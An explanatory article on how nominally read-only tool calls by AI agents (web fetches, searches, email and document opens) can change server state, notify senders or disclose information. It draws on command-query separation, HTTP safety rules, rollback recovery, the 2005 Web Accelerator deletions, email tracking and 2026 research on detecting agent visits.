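# Hidden side effects of read-only tool calls by AI agents

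## What makes a tool call read-only, and when does an agent's work become final?

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can look things up and carry out tasks as well as produce text. Much of its work is looking things up by fetching web pages, running searches, opening documents and querying databases. Programmers usually sort an agent's actions into reads, which are meant only to observe, and writes, which change something, and they let reads run with much less supervision. But a read can have side effects. Opening a page may alter a record on the server, alert the page's owner that somebody has opened it, or reveal to an outside company what the agent is working on. These effects usually stay hidden because the agent may get back a result that shows no sign of them.

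### The agent loop and the invoice task

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer gives it descriptions of tools, each with a name, a sentence or two on what the tool does, and the arguments it takes. A tool call is a request for one of these tools that the model writes in a fixed, structured form. A surrounding program, the runtime, checks whether the request needs a person's approval, runs it, and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The model then produces either another tool call or a final answer.

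In the plain version of this loop, the model waits for each result before continuing. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what agents reveal through the calls they send, points out that tools turn an agent into a distributed system, since a single user request can involve model services, data stores and business software on many machines. The runtime coordinates these parts. It keeps a log, repeats failed calls and, in some designs, saves copies of the agent's state so that after a crash or a wrong turn it can return to an earlier point and continue from there. This is called rollback, and it restores whatever the runtime saved, typically the conversation so far, the working files and the plan.

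Suppose a company's accounts department asks an agent to settle an invoice from a small printing firm. The agent searches the mailbox, opens the firm's email and follows the link to the invoice on the firm's billing site. It then searches the web to check that the firm exists and that the bank details look right. Finally, it queries the company's ledger, a database of payments, and finds that a colleague paid the invoice last week. The agent reports this and stops without paying anyone. The runtime's log shows four reads and no writes.

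### Questions and commands

The idea that a program should separate queries, which return information, from commands, which change something, is much older than AI agents. Bertrand Meyer coined the term "command-query separation" in his textbook *Object-Oriented Software Construction*, as the software writer Martin Fowler recounts in *Command Query Separation* (2005). In the chapter *Principles of class design*, Meyer summarizes the rule as "asking a question should not change the answer".

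Meyer's standard counterexample is getint, a function in the C tradition that reads the next number from an input file and returns it. Although it looks like a question, each call also moves the reading position forward. Two calls in a row therefore return different numbers, and getint() + getint() does not equal 2 × getint(), unless the file happens to repeat a number. Meyer's remedy is to split the function into a command that advances to the next number and a query that returns the number last read. A programmer can then repeat the query and get the same result each time.

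The rule preserves referential transparency, the property that one can replace an expression with its value without changing anything else. This property also makes reads convenient for an agent's runtime. If a query really changes nothing, the runtime may repeat it, cache its answer, or discard the answer.

Fowler's version of the principle says that a query must not change the *observable* state of the system, but it leaves open who is observing. Meyer counts sending a message over a network as a side effect, along with printing a page and moving a robot arm, even when no object inside the program changes. He is discussing commands there, and his rule forbids only certain kinds of side effects in queries, so a function that fetches data from another machine has a side effect by his wider definition but need not break his rule. The programmer Mark Seemann, who has taught the principle, writes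 in ploeh blog's *applications and their side effects* (2015) that perhaps the most common puzzle people bring to him is about auditing, because the law in some fields requires a record of every question asked, which means no query there can be free of side effects.

### Safe and idempotent requests

HTTP, the protocol that browsers and other programs use to request things from web servers, draws a similar distinction. Every request names a method, such as GET to retrieve a page or POST to submit a form. *HTTP Semantics*, the current standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines a method as safe if the client does not request or expect any state change on the server. GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE are safe. A method is idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect on the server as one.

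Every safe method is idempotent, but some idempotent methods are not safe. Suppose an agent sends a DELETE request for a draft payment in the accounts department's payment system. The first request removes the draft and repeating it changes nothing further, so DELETE is idempotent but not safe. Submitting a payment by POST is ordinarily neither, since two submissions may create two payments.

Safety exists so that search engines' crawlers can follow links and caches can fetch pages in advance "without fear of causing harm". It also lets a browser warn the user only before unsafe actions. Idempotence lets a client resend a request if the connection breaks before the answer arrives, even though the client cannot tell whether the server acted on the first one.

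These definitions describe what the client asks for, so servers can still do things that nobody requested. In *Building Protocols with HTTP*, a guide for people who design services on top of HTTP, Nottingham writes that a GET request should have no side effects that matter to the client, because existing programs "can and do retry" GET requests that fail. Whoever writes the server should therefore make repeated GETs harmless, though nothing in the protocol enforces this.

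An agent's runtime has less information than either tradition assumes. Meyer notes that a simple tool could examine a function's body and report whether it has a side effect by his definition. But a runtime that calls a remote tool normally cannot see the tool's code. It relies on a name like "get_invoice", an HTTP method, or a label from the tool's own supplier. A nominally read-only call is one that counts as a read on such grounds.

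### When output becomes final

Researchers in fault-tolerant computing ask whether a system can undo an action, rather than whether the action changes anything. Programs that run for a long time on many machines save their state at intervals, in what are called checkpoints. After a crash, a program restarts from its last checkpoint and loses only the work done since. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes what goes wrong when the program has sent messages since that checkpoint.

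A timeline shows the problem. The process in it is invented, and orders stock from an outside warehouse.

1. At 10:00 the process saves a checkpoint.
2. At 10:01 a sales figure arrives. On the strength of it the process orders 40 boxes.
3. At 10:02 the machine crashes. The process has saved nothing since 10:00.
4. At 10:03 the process restarts from the 10:00 checkpoint, with no trace of the sales figure or of the order.
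5. At 10:04 a newer sales figure arrives, and the process orders 25 boxes.

The warehouse now has orders for 65 boxes, but the process has a record of only 25. If the recipient had been another process inside the same system, recovery could have rolled it back too, to a point before the first message arrived. Elnozahy and colleagues describe this for internal messages and warn that one rollback can set off another until the whole system is back where it began. But recovery cannot roll back the outside world. They observe that a printer cannot unprint a character and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has handed to a customer.

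The output commit rule therefore requires that before a system sends anything to the outside world, it must make sure that it can recover the state from which it sends it, whatever fails later. Under this rule, the process in the example would have saved the sales figure before ordering the 40 boxes. After the crash, it could then have worked forward to the same order and known that it had already placed it. The survey gives a similar rule for input. A system should save what it receives before acting on it, because the outside world may be unable to supply the same data twice.

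The survey covers rollback after crashes, but an agent's runtime may also discard a line of work because the model has changed course or a person has rejected the plan. Writing the state to disk before each call protects against crashes but not against these changes, because the runtime then drops the saved state on purpose. For an agent, the output commit rule therefore also requires holding the call until the agent has settled on the course of action that needs it. Mohammadi and colleagues make the same distinction with two lists, one of every call the runtime sent, including those it later abandoned, and one of the calls whose results or effects it ultimately used.

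### A read is a request and an answer

Programmers tend to think of a read as something that comes in. But a read from another system has two halves, an outgoing request and an incoming answer, and the request goes first. By the standards of the rollback literature that request is already output. The four reads in the invoice task look like this when split:

| Read | What goes out, and to whom | What comes back |
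|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Search terms and a request for one message, to the mail provider | The supplier's email |
| Invoice link | The link's full address, to the supplier's billing site | The invoice |
| Web search | The supplier's name and other search words, to a search company | Pages about the supplier |
| Ledger | A database query, to the company's own database server | Past payments |

Rollback can undo what is in the right-hand column but not what is in the middle column. The runtime can delete the email, the invoice and the search results from the agent's working memory, and the agent will continue as though it had never seen them. Unlike the other three requests, the ledger request stays within the company, which matters a good deal for privacy. But the database server is still outside the agent's checkpoint, so restoring the conversation does not restore the server. Only a read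 that stays within what the runtime itself saves and restores, such as opening a file in the agent's own working copy, avoids this problem.

An outgoing request can have three kinds of effect. A state change alters data or resources on the system that the agent reads. The billing site might switch the invoice from "sent" to "viewed" and stop sending reminders. A notification lets someone know that the reading took place, as when the site alerts a clerk at the printing firm that the customer has opened the invoice. A disclosure gives information to whoever receives or can see the request, through its content, destination or timing. The search company, for example, learns that somebody at this firm is checking up on a particular printer. Even if the query is empty, the destination can reveal the subject, as in Mohammadi and colleagues' example of a request to a document collection on cancer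 care or immigration. One fetch of the invoice link could have all three effects.

Rollback undoes none of these effects, for somewhat different reasons. A state change sits in somebody else's database, which the runtime's checkpoint does not include. Sometimes a second action can reverse it, such as marking an email as unread again, but that is a new request with effects of its own, and it requires a record of what changed. The runtime usually has that record for a write, because the change was the purpose of the call, but a read gives it no sign that there is anything to reverse. A person who has seen a notification already knows the fact in it, and a later correction only draws attention to that fact.

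For disclosure, Mohammadi and colleagues state as a formal proposition that if an observer keeps what it sees outside the runtime's control, no policy that acts after the agent has committed to a course of action can remove that information from the observer's view. Their second proposition is that permission to read does not imply privacy. Both follow almost directly from the definitions, so they need no experiment. The first depends on the observer keeping the information, and an observer that keeps no logs, or deletes them under contract, holds less. However, the runtime cannot delete those logs itself and, in most cases, cannot check whether the observer has done so.

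If every request to another machine counts as output, a runtime that strictly followed the output commit rule would hold back each web search until the agent had settled its plan, and the agent often needs the search to settle the plan. Elnozahy and colleagues acknowledge that careful handling of output causes delay and slows execution even in conventional systems. Many reads also do nothing worse than add a line to a log. These are good reasons not to hold back every read, but they don't justify exempting a call from scrutiny because its name begins with "get".

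### What runtimes allow reads to do

Exemption is, roughly, what reads receive in practice. They commonly enjoy four privileges, each of which has a respectable ancestor in the older literature.

Approval is the most visible of these. A runtime will often ask a person before it sends a payment or deletes a file, but run a fetch or a search without asking. This resembles the IETF's advice that a browser should make users aware of an unsafe action before requesting it. In the invoice task, the accounts department would have had to approve a payment, but no one had to approve the visit to the billing site.

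When a read times out, the runtime retries it, following the HTTP standard's reasoning that idempotent requests can be repeated. That reasoning holds for the answer the agent receives. But if the billing site counts visits or alerts its clerk on each request, two attempts produce two effects, and the agent's transcript may show only the attempt that succeeded.

Runtimes also run reads in parallel to save time. If the model requests the web search and the ledger query together, the runtime sends both at once. This is harmless if neither call can affect the other's answer, as Meyer's rule would guarantee. But two simultaneous calls to a function like getint would each take a different number from the file, and which call got which would depend on chance.

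The last privilege is running reads before they are needed. The IETF had caches in mind when it mentioned fetching pages in advance, and agent runtimes extend the idea to speculative calls, which they send before the agent has decided that it needs the result. For example, a runtime might search the web for the printing firm while the model is still working through the supplier's email. If the email turns out to be a thank-you note for last week's payment, the runtime drops the search results, but the search company keeps the query.

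## When does fetching a URL do more than fetch?

To read a web page, an agent's runtime sends a GET request to its URL, and a server sends back the page. GET is one of HTTP's safe methods, but the IETF allows for servers that respond to a safe request in ways that are harmful or "not entirely read-only". The IETF stresses that the client did not ask for the extra behaviour and "cannot be held accountable for it".

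Most servers log every request, and under the HTTP standard a request still counts as safe even if the log eventually fills the disk and the server fails. Following an advertisement on the web is also a safe request, although it often adds a charge to the advertiser's account.

An agent can easily cause that charge. When the agent in the invoice task searches the web for the printing firm, the top result may be the firm's own advertisement. If the agent opens it, the firm may pay for a visit from a customer it already has, even though no person saw the advertisement.

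### Who answers for an unrequested effect

RFC (Request for Comments) 1945, the IETF document that described HTTP/1.0 in 1996, says that by convention GET and HEAD requests should only retrieve information. The passage, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, concedes that nobody can guarantee these requests have no side effects, since "some dynamic resources consider that a feature". It concludes that users are not accountable for such effects because they did not request them.

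That version excuses the user, a person sitting at a browser. The same passage makes software developers responsible for telling the user about any action that may have unexpected significance. Holtman (1998), in *The Safe Response Header Field*, similarly explained "unsafe" as causing side effects for which the user will be held accountable. So from early on, "safe" was partly about blame, and a request could be safe in this sense and still do damage.

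The current standard excuses the client, the program that sends the request. In a 2017 message to the IETF's HTTP working group, Rose suggested that this is because the client presumably has no way of knowing what the server is doing. He thought the position was different for a party that knows or could know, such as the server itself.

That reasoning suits an agent less well than it suits a browser or a search engine's crawler, which follows links without understanding them. A language model usually has the text around a link, and often the address, before it asks the runtime to open it. If the text is "Cancel my order" and the address ends in "do=cancel", the agent has good evidence of what will happen, and it is hard to argue that its operator could not have known. If the address is a string of random characters under the words "View details", the agent knows no more than a browser would.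 The reasoning can therefore apply to one link on a page but not to another.

Scale further weakens the assurance that safe methods are harmless. The IETF expects that *reasonable* use of a safe method will cause no harm, loss of property or unusual burden on the server. One person opening one page is plainly reasonable use, but an agent's use is less clearly reasonable when it opens every link on a site to answer a question that two pages would have settled.

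If an agent deletes its own user's files by following a badly designed link, the user can fairly blame the website's owner, but the files are still gone.

### Links that delete

The best-known case came in May 2005, shortly after Google released Web Accelerator, a program that people installed to make web pages load faster. It fetched the pages behind links before anyone clicked on them. 37signals, a software company, described the result in Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on its blog. Some users of Backpack, the company's online organiser, had reported that their pages were disappearing. By the company's account, this is what happened:

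1. A user signed in to Backpack and opened a page containing links such as "delete this".
2. The accelerator, which worked from the user's own browser, requested the address behind each link.
3. The "Are you sure?" message that developers often attach to such links did not help. It is a small script that runs when somebody clicks, and a program that requests the address directly never triggers it.
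4. The server received what looked like an ordinary GET from a signed-in user, and deleted the page.

37signals stopped the damage by adding code that kept the accelerator from fetching these links in advance. The company also advised other developers to refuse any request whose header marked it as a prefetch.

Readers added their own cases in the comments. One said the accelerator had deleted important sales leads from his company's database. Another could not use his webmail because the accelerator kept following the "sign out" link. A third had built systems that lock a record when somebody opens it for editing, so that two people cannot change it at once. He pointed out that with prefetching, the first person to sign in would lock everything.

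These are blog comments, and the commenters did not agree on the facts. In one commenter's tests, the accelerator fetched only pages he had explicitly marked for prefetching. Another opened administration pages full of delete links and lost nothing, and a third suspected that Google's servers were showing people copies of one another's pages. The account from 37signals is the most direct evidence, because the company investigated its own service and changed its code as a result. The thread does not show how common the problem was.

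Google defended the program by appealing to the HTTP standard. Deaton (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, an October message to a WordPress developers' mailing list, quoted what appears to be Google's own explanation. According to this explanation, the program fetched only links that should have no side effects, and in practice it skipped encrypted pages and any address containing a question mark. Skipping those addresses was a reasonable guess, because a question mark usually introduces parameters, as in "page?do=delete". But a site can just as easily put the action in the main part of the address, as in "/pages/12/delete", and the filter would let that through.

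Developers built delete buttons this way because an ordinary link always sends a GET, while sending a POST takes a form or a script. Several commenters found this clumsy when a page needs dozens of small buttons. David Heinemeier Hansson, who argued against Google in the thread, also pointed out that automatic programs had until then been unable to reach pages behind a login. Under the version of the standard then in force, GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything but retrieve, and many developers had taken the login as a good enough reason for an exception.

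Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, at first took the same side, citing the IETF's definition of "SHOULD NOT", which allows exceptions for valid reasons. He changed his mind the same day, when he realised that even without Web Accelerator, a malicious web page could make a signed-in visitor's browser send the same dangerous GET requests. The current IETF standard is stricter. Where an address selects an unsafe action, it requires the owner to disable that action for safe methods, and it warns of "unfortunate side effects" when automated programs visit every link.

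An agent that works in its user's signed-in browser has the same access Web Accelerator had. Unlike Web Accelerator, it can read the labels on links and choose which to open. But if the accounts department asks it to check that all the links on an internal page still work, and it follows the request literally, it will open every link, including any that delete things.

### Links that work only once

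Many websites send a link by email to confirm an address, reset a password or sign someone in without a password. The link contains a long random code, or token, that the server accepts only once. This limits the damage if somebody else finds the link later, but it also means that opening the link performs the action.

Email security software caused this problem well before AI agents did. Some mail systems visit the links in incoming email and check the responses to catch fraudulent messages. Auth0's *Safelinks process*, a support note from a sign-in provider, describes how the scanner's GET request uses up the token, so the real user gets an error when they click the link. Supabase, which provides databases and sign-in for app developers, warns of the same problem and gives Microsoft's Safe Links email protection as an example. It suggests sending a code for the user to type in, or linking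 to a page where the user must press a button.

The opposite failure, in which the scanner completes an action the recipient didn't want, may be worse. According to Trusona, which sells sign-in technology, someone can register for a service with another person's email address. The service emails a confirmation link to that address, the mail scanner opens it, and the service takes this as proof that the mailbox owner agreed. Trusona has an interest in the subject because it sells an alternative, but each step follows from how such links work.

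Exempting a website from scanning may not prevent this. In *Possible major problem with MS Defender scanning/clicking links*, a thread on Microsoft's community forum, one reply says an exemption stops the system from rewriting the site's links, but the system may still visit them as a test.

An agent with access to a mailbox can cause both failures. Suppose the printing firm's billing site sends a one-time sign-in link with each invoice. The agent opens the link and reads the invoice, and a colleague who clicks the same link an hour later gets an error. If the runtime crashes before saving the invoice and then restores an earlier checkpoint, the agent will also get the error when it reopens the link. Elnozahy and colleagues' rule about saving input before acting on it is meant to handle this situation.

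Bulk email often carries a hidden field, List-Unsubscribe, with an address for leaving the mailing list. Levine and Herkula (2017), in *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers*, explain that anti-spam software often fetches every address in such fields, and that the sender can't automatically tell these fetches from requests by the recipient. Senders therefore answered a GET with a page asking the reader to confirm. This protected subscribers from accidental removal but made leaving a list more work, and people who find leaving too difficult tend to report the messages as junk.

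RFC 8058, the standard for one-click unsubscribing from mailing lists, uses the HTTP method to distinguish opening an unsubscribe link from unsubscribing, so both can use the same URL. A GET request brings up a confirmation page. A POST request containing the text "List-Unsubscribe=One-Click" removes the subscriber at once, and mail software must not send it without the user's consent. The POST carries no cookies or login, so the URL has to identify the subscriber, preferably with a code that is hard to forge. Without such a code, a spammer could fill junk mail with unsubscribe links for somebody else's mailing list, and recipients who reported the spam could cause that list's subscribers to be removed.

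The design works only as long as automatic scanners fetch with GET and don't send POST requests. Levine and Herkula also acknowledge that senders of junk mail have long been able to trigger GET requests to other people's servers by putting URLs in a message and waiting for spam filters to fetch them. An agent that opens links in incoming mail gives senders another way to do this, and unlike a spam filter, it may be signed in to the sites it visits.

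### Requests that cost money

HTTP has long reserved the status code 402 Payment Required, but websites have only recently begun to use it, mainly to charge automated visitors. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, offers a scheme called Pay Per Crawl, in which a website's owner sets a price for each request. A crawler that makes no offer gets a 402 response stating the price. A crawler can also include a maximum price in a header of its GET request. If that covers the site's price, the server sends the page, Cloudflare charges the site's price, and a response header confirms the amount.

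The IETF's excuse does not fit this request, because the client has agreed in advance to pay. The GET arguably remains technically safe, since the definition concerns state on the website's server and the charge falls on an account at Cloudflare, but someone still has to pay the bill. Automatic retries also become riskier. If the connection breaks after Cloudflare records the charge but before the page arrives, a client that repeats the GET may pay twice, unless the payment system recognises the repetition.

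x402 is a separate, open-source scheme that uses the same status code. According to squirrelscan's *HTTP 402 for crawlers*, the documentation of a website-checking tool, the server's 402 response includes structured data describing how to pay. As of April 2026, Classmethod, a technology blog, described x402 as generally available for any web server, with payment in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and Pay Per Crawl as still in closed beta. AVSISP, a web hosting firm, reported that on 1 July 2026 Cloudflare announced a change to "Pay Per Use", under which publishers earn money when an AI search result uses their content or when an agent buys access on demand. If a charge can depend on later use, a runtime may not know the full cost of a page when it fetches it.

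These schemes are still easier to control than charges for advertisements, because the client sees a price. Under Cloudflare's scheme, a runtime that never includes an offer gets a 402 response and is not charged. But if somebody configures a standing offer and forgets about it, every later fetch could become a purchase. Squirrelscan notes that website owners who mean to charge a company for copying thousands of pages to train a model may also end up charging a person's assistant that needs one page.

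### The burden of many reads

Even a request that changes no data uses the server's time. During the Web Accelerator dispute, one commenter said that some safe links, such as saved searches, can put considerable load on a server. He asked other developers, hypothetically, whether their sites could handle 20 times the traffic overnight. A program that fetches ahead makes the server prepare every search result, including the ones a person would ignore.

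Anthropic's crawler fetched roughly 24,000 pages for every visitor it sent back to a website in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Pay Per Crawl*, a glossary entry from the blogging service inblog that cites Cloudflare data. The figure was roughly 1,300 for OpenAI and about 5 for Google's search crawler.

These ratios are a better measure of what publishers receive in return than of the load on their servers. A ratio can rise because a crawler fetches more pages or because it sends fewer visitors, and it doesn't account for how much work each page takes to serve. The ratios also mostly describe bulk collection by crawlers rather than an agent looking something up for one person. The load an agent puts on a server depends on factors such as how many results it opens for each question and whether it keeps a copy of a page or fetches it again.

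The extra visits also distort what site owners know about their readers. In 2005, commenters asked whether prefetched pages would count as page views and whether advertisers would pay for ads that nobody saw. The same questions apply when an agent opens ten pages to use one.

### What a GET-only rule prevents

To limit what an agent can do on the web, an operator can configure its network to let out only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. A HEAD request is like a GET request but returns no page content, and an OPTIONS request returns the kinds of request a server accepts. The rule is simple, and a program can check it without understanding the website, but it blocks some harmless requests and allows some harmful ones.

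| Request | Does the rule allow it? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting a payment by POST | No | The payment is stopped |
| One-click unsubscribe by POST | No | The subscription continues |
| A complex database search sent by POST | No | The agent loses a harmless read |
| Opening a "delete" link | Yes | The site may delete the item |
| Opening a one-time sign-in link | Yes | The link stops working |
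| Following an advertisement | Yes | The advertiser may pay |
| A GET with an offer to pay | Yes | The agent's operator may pay |

The rule works best with services that follow the HTTP standard carefully. If the accounts department's payment system accepts payments only by POST, an agent under this rule cannot pay an invoice there, however badly it misunderstands its task. This protection also depends on the payment system's design, so it disappears if the system accepts payments through a link as well.

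The operator also has to enforce the rule somewhere the method is visible. When software reaches an encrypted website through a proxy, a server that passes on its traffic, it normally sends the proxy a CONNECT request naming the destination. According to the IETF, the proxy then opens a tunnel to that destination and forwards data blindly in both directions. Because the traffic inside the tunnel is encrypted, the proxy cannot distinguish a GET from a DELETE. The operator must either decrypt the traffic at the proxy or check the method in the software that sends the request.

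Limiting an agent to GET requests can also make a read less private. The IETF notes that POST can carry sensitive information, such as what someone has typed into a search form, in the body of the message instead of in the address. With GET, the agent generally has to put its search terms in the address, which other systems are more likely to log. An address can also carry private data out of the company, even when the page it leads to is of no interest.

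### The QUERY method

HTTP has long been awkward for complex searches. GET is safe, but the search terms have to fit in the URL, and systems along the way may limit its length. POST has room for a long search, but the method doesn't show whether a request reads data or changes it. GraphQL, a language for requesting data from web services, and Elasticsearch, a search system, both use POST for complex reads (InfoQ, 2026), so a runtime can't tell from the method that these requests are safe to repeat.

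In an earlier attempt to solve this, Holtman proposed in 1998 that a server's response could include a Safe header to indicate that repeating the request would do no harm. The client would learn this only after sending the request, so the header could help it decide whether to retry but not whether to send the request in the first place.

*The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines QUERY as a request that carries its search in the body, like POST, and is safe and idempotent, like GET. The IETF published it as RFC 10008 in June 2026. *RFC 10008 on The HTTP QUERY Method* (RFC Editor, 2026) lists it as a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards process.

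The QUERY method would let an agent's runtime allow complex searches without allowing every POST, repeat a search after a connection failure, and keep search terms out of the URL. Reschke and colleagues mention the last point as a reason to prefer QUERY when a search contains sensitive information, though the server still receives all of it.

QUERY gives no stronger guarantee about side effects than GET. It counts as safe only with regard to the resource the client is searching, so the server may create other resources. For example, it may save the answer and return a temporary address where the client can collect it. Reschke and colleagues advise against including sensitive parts of the search in this address. A developer could also attach a harmful action to QUERY, just as developers attached deletions to GET, and a runtime could not detect it.

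Support for QUERY is at an early stage. In September 2026, InfoQ reported that developers had added it to a widely shared HTTP library for the Rust programming language and were tracking requests for it in several other tools, and it expected adoption to take years. A network rule that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS will block QUERY until somebody adds it. In the meantime, the method alone doesn't show whether a POST request only reads data, so a runtime needs information about the service before it can let an agent send a complex search by POST.

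## Who is told that an agent opened a page, an email or a document?

Some reads change nothing but still notify somebody. Servers ordinarily log requests, and many email senders and document owners also use tools that report who opened what and when. These tools were designed to track human readers, but an agent can also trigger them, depending mostly on how its software loads the page.

### From an image to a log entry

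An email written in HTML, the language of web pages, can display pictures that sit on a distant server. The reader's mail program has to request them when it shows the message, and a tracking pixel turns that request into a signal. *Robust identification of email tracking* (2018), a paper on detecting such images, and *SoK: Securing Email* (2018), a survey of email security, describe how it works:

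1. The sender's software creates a separate image address for each recipient, for example by adding a code that stands for the recipient's email address.
2. It puts the image, often a single invisible dot, into the message.
3. When somebody opens the message, the mail program requests the image from that address.
4. The server returns the image and writes a line in its log.
5. The sender looks up the code and learns which recipient opened which message.

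The log line holds the time, the IP address and the user agent, a short text with the program's name and version. The IP address often reveals the reader's rough location or employer. If the reader uses webmail, the request may also include cookies that link the reader to earlier visits and a referrer, the address of the page that displayed the image.

Blocking tiny images is not enough to prevent tracking. *Feedback to the European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 2/2023* (2024), a response to EU guidance on tracking, points out that large visible images, fonts and stylesheets can track a reader just as well. A sender can also use a stylesheet meant for printing to learn that somebody printed the message, so an agent that saves a PDF copy through the print function might also notify the sender.

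On web pages, browsers have made images from outside companies less useful for tracking, and trackers have moved to scripts. According to *SoK: Advances and Open Problems in Web Tracking* (2025), these scripts run with the same privileges as the page's own code and can collect much more than images can, including session replays, which reconstruct what a visitor did on the page.

### Links, receipts and viewing records

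A tracked link records a click from any program that follows it, even one that cannot display images. Amazon's bulk email service rewrites every link in a message, according to AWS's *Amazon SES email sending metrics FAQs*. Usually, each rewritten link points to a tracking server, which logs the click and then redirects the browser to the page the reader wanted. The sample click record in the *Events reference* from Halon, an email software company, contains the time, the recipient, the message's ID, the IP address, the user agent and the destination.

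An email sender can openly request a read receipt, a notice that the recipient's mail program may send back when somebody displays the message. Some programs ask the reader first, some send the notice automatically and some ignore the request. An agent that fetches the text through a mail provider's API may never trigger a receipt, although on some mail servers marking the message as read can trigger one.

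Document-sharing and electronic signing services can track views without hidden images, because the reader must open the document through the service. The service can record which account or personal link opened it and show the owner a list of viewers. A signing service typically keeps the time of viewing alongside the signature. If an agent opens a contract with a colleague's account, the service records the view under the colleague's name.

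Link previews can notify somebody even when the agent hasn't opened the page. Many chat applications show a title and a picture below a link. To make this preview, the sender's device or the chat company's server requests the page as soon as somebody posts the link. Suppose the agent in the invoice task asks a colleague in the company chat, "Is this the invoice you paid?" and pastes the address. The billing site receives a visit, but the runtime's log shows only the message to the colleague. If the address is unique to the accounts department, the site may record the department as the visitor.

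### What the agent's software loads

Agents differ greatly in how much of a page they request. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that general chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity typically fetch a page with a simple HTTP request, like the command-line program cURL, and run none of its scripts. A browser agent, which operates a real web browser, loads the whole page, including its images and scripts.

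| How the agent reads | Does a pixel report it? | Does a tracked link report it? | IP address in the log | User's login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail tool that returns text only | No | Only if the agent opens the link | None | Stays with the mail provider |
| Plain web fetch | No | Yes | The machine that runs the fetch, often the AI company's | Usually absent |
| Browser in the cloud | Yes | Yes | A data centre, or a household connection that the service routes through | Present if the user signed in there |
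| Agent in the user's own browser | Yes | Yes | The user's own | Often present |

AWS confirms the table's first row, saying that its email-sending service cannot detect when a message is opened in a text-only mail program. The case in the last row reveals the most. Fayolle and colleagues found that Claude for Chrome, an agent that runs as a browser extension, can inherit the user's cookies, so a site may recognise a returning customer even when the link contains no personal code. ChatGPT Agent, Skyvern and OpenClaw kept cookies from one session to the next, while Crawl4AI and BrowserUse did so only if configured to.

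A runtime can also refuse to load certain addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a rule that lets the company's agents load an address automatically only if an independent crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise the agent must try another site or the user must approve the visit. OpenAI introduced the rule to stop private data leaking through addresses, but it should also prevent many notifications, because a tracking pixel or invoice link made for one recipient will rarely be in a public index.

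### When a mail provider loads the images

Some mail systems use an image proxy, which requests images on the reader's behalf. If the proxy fetches an image only when somebody opens the message, the sender learns the time of opening but sees the proxy's IP address instead of the reader's. Other systems fetch and cache all images when the message arrives. *SoK: Securing Email* notes that this hides when the recipient reads the message. Fetching on arrival also gives the sender a record of an opening that may never have happened.

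The sender's software may not distinguish an agent opening an email from a person opening it. AWS's *Monitor email sending using Amazon SES event publishing* defines an "Open" event as the recipient having received the message and opened it in their mail program, but the server detects only a request for the tracking image. AWS also counts every repeated open as a separate event and warns that the counts can be skewed. A browser agent that reloads a message three times after errors may therefore look like a person who read it repeatedly.

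These errors distort the open rate, the share of recipients who appear to have opened a message. Suppose a sender emails 1,000 people and 250 read the message. The pixel loads for 200 of them but not for the other 50, whose agents read the text for them. Mail providers load the images in advance for another 300 people who never look at the message. The sender sees an open rate of 50% instead of the true 25%, and the 50 people whose agents read the message count as having ignored it.

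Companies use tracking pixels to trigger marketing automation as well as to measure opens, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. A sender might send a follow-up three days after someone opens an email without replying, or drop people who never seem to open anything. An agent that reads an email in a browser can trigger an unwanted follow-up, and one that reads only the text can get its user dropped from the list.

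The law is starting to limit email tracking. In April 2026 France's data protection authority, CNIL, published a recommendation under which senders need the recipient's prior consent for tracking pixels in email, with some exemptions. The recommendation does not cover tracked links (CNIL, 2026), which an agent would still trigger by following them.

### The disputed message

Suppose that in the invoice task, the accounts department is instead disputing the cost of a reprint with the printing firm. On Monday evening, the firm emails its final offer through a service that tracks when emails are opened. The agent opens the message in webmail at 6:10 on Tuesday morning while working through the inbox, and writes a summary that nobody reads until Thursday.

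The firm's records now show that the accounts department saw the offer early on Tuesday. The firm's owner waits a day, takes the silence for a refusal and cancels the discount. An employee who had opened the message would at least have known that the firm might expect an answer.

The agent could have read the same offer without loading the pixel if its tool had returned only the text, but it would have lost that protection by following the link to the revised invoice. If the company's mail provider loads images on arrival, the firm would have seen an "open" on Monday evening whether or not the agent ran. That "open" would not be evidence of anything the company did, but an owner who did not know this would draw the same wrong conclusion.

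### How a site can recognise an agent

The owner might have been more patient if he had known that software opened the message. The log does not directly record this, but several research groups showed in 2026 that sites can often infer it.

Fayolle and colleagues built nine test sites with different defences and recorded visits by six agents, older automation tools, and humans using the researchers' own machines. They then trained a classifier on 1,370 of these visits to identify which tool had made each one, or whether it was a human. It was right about 60% of the time from the IP address and network alone. Details of the browser, such as its screen size and the permissions it reported, raised this to 93%, and all the signals together raised it to 99.3%. ChatGPT Agent was especially easy to spot because it always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores. "Stealth"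 modes often made agents easier to spot, because they changed some details and left others that did not match.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, compared how AI agents and people behave on web pages. They ran seven agents through 1,000 trials each and asked 56 students to do the same tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Using browser details alone, their classifier scored about 0.8 out of 1, partly because three of the agents looked identical on the same Mac. Using typing, scrolling and mouse movement, it scored nearly perfectly. ChatGPT Agent pasted text into forms, for example, while Skyvern filled in most of a long answer at once and typed only the last 20 characters. The classifier recognised all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. The comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on those same seven agents, whereas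 Cloudflare's service has to handle any visitor to its customers' sites.

A site can learn less from an agent's behaviour when the agent only reads. Opening an invoice, for example, involves no typing and perhaps one scroll. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reached 100% accuracy with full recordings of visits to their own test site. After only three requests, their classifier scored a little over 60%, although signals from the network connection were already useful.

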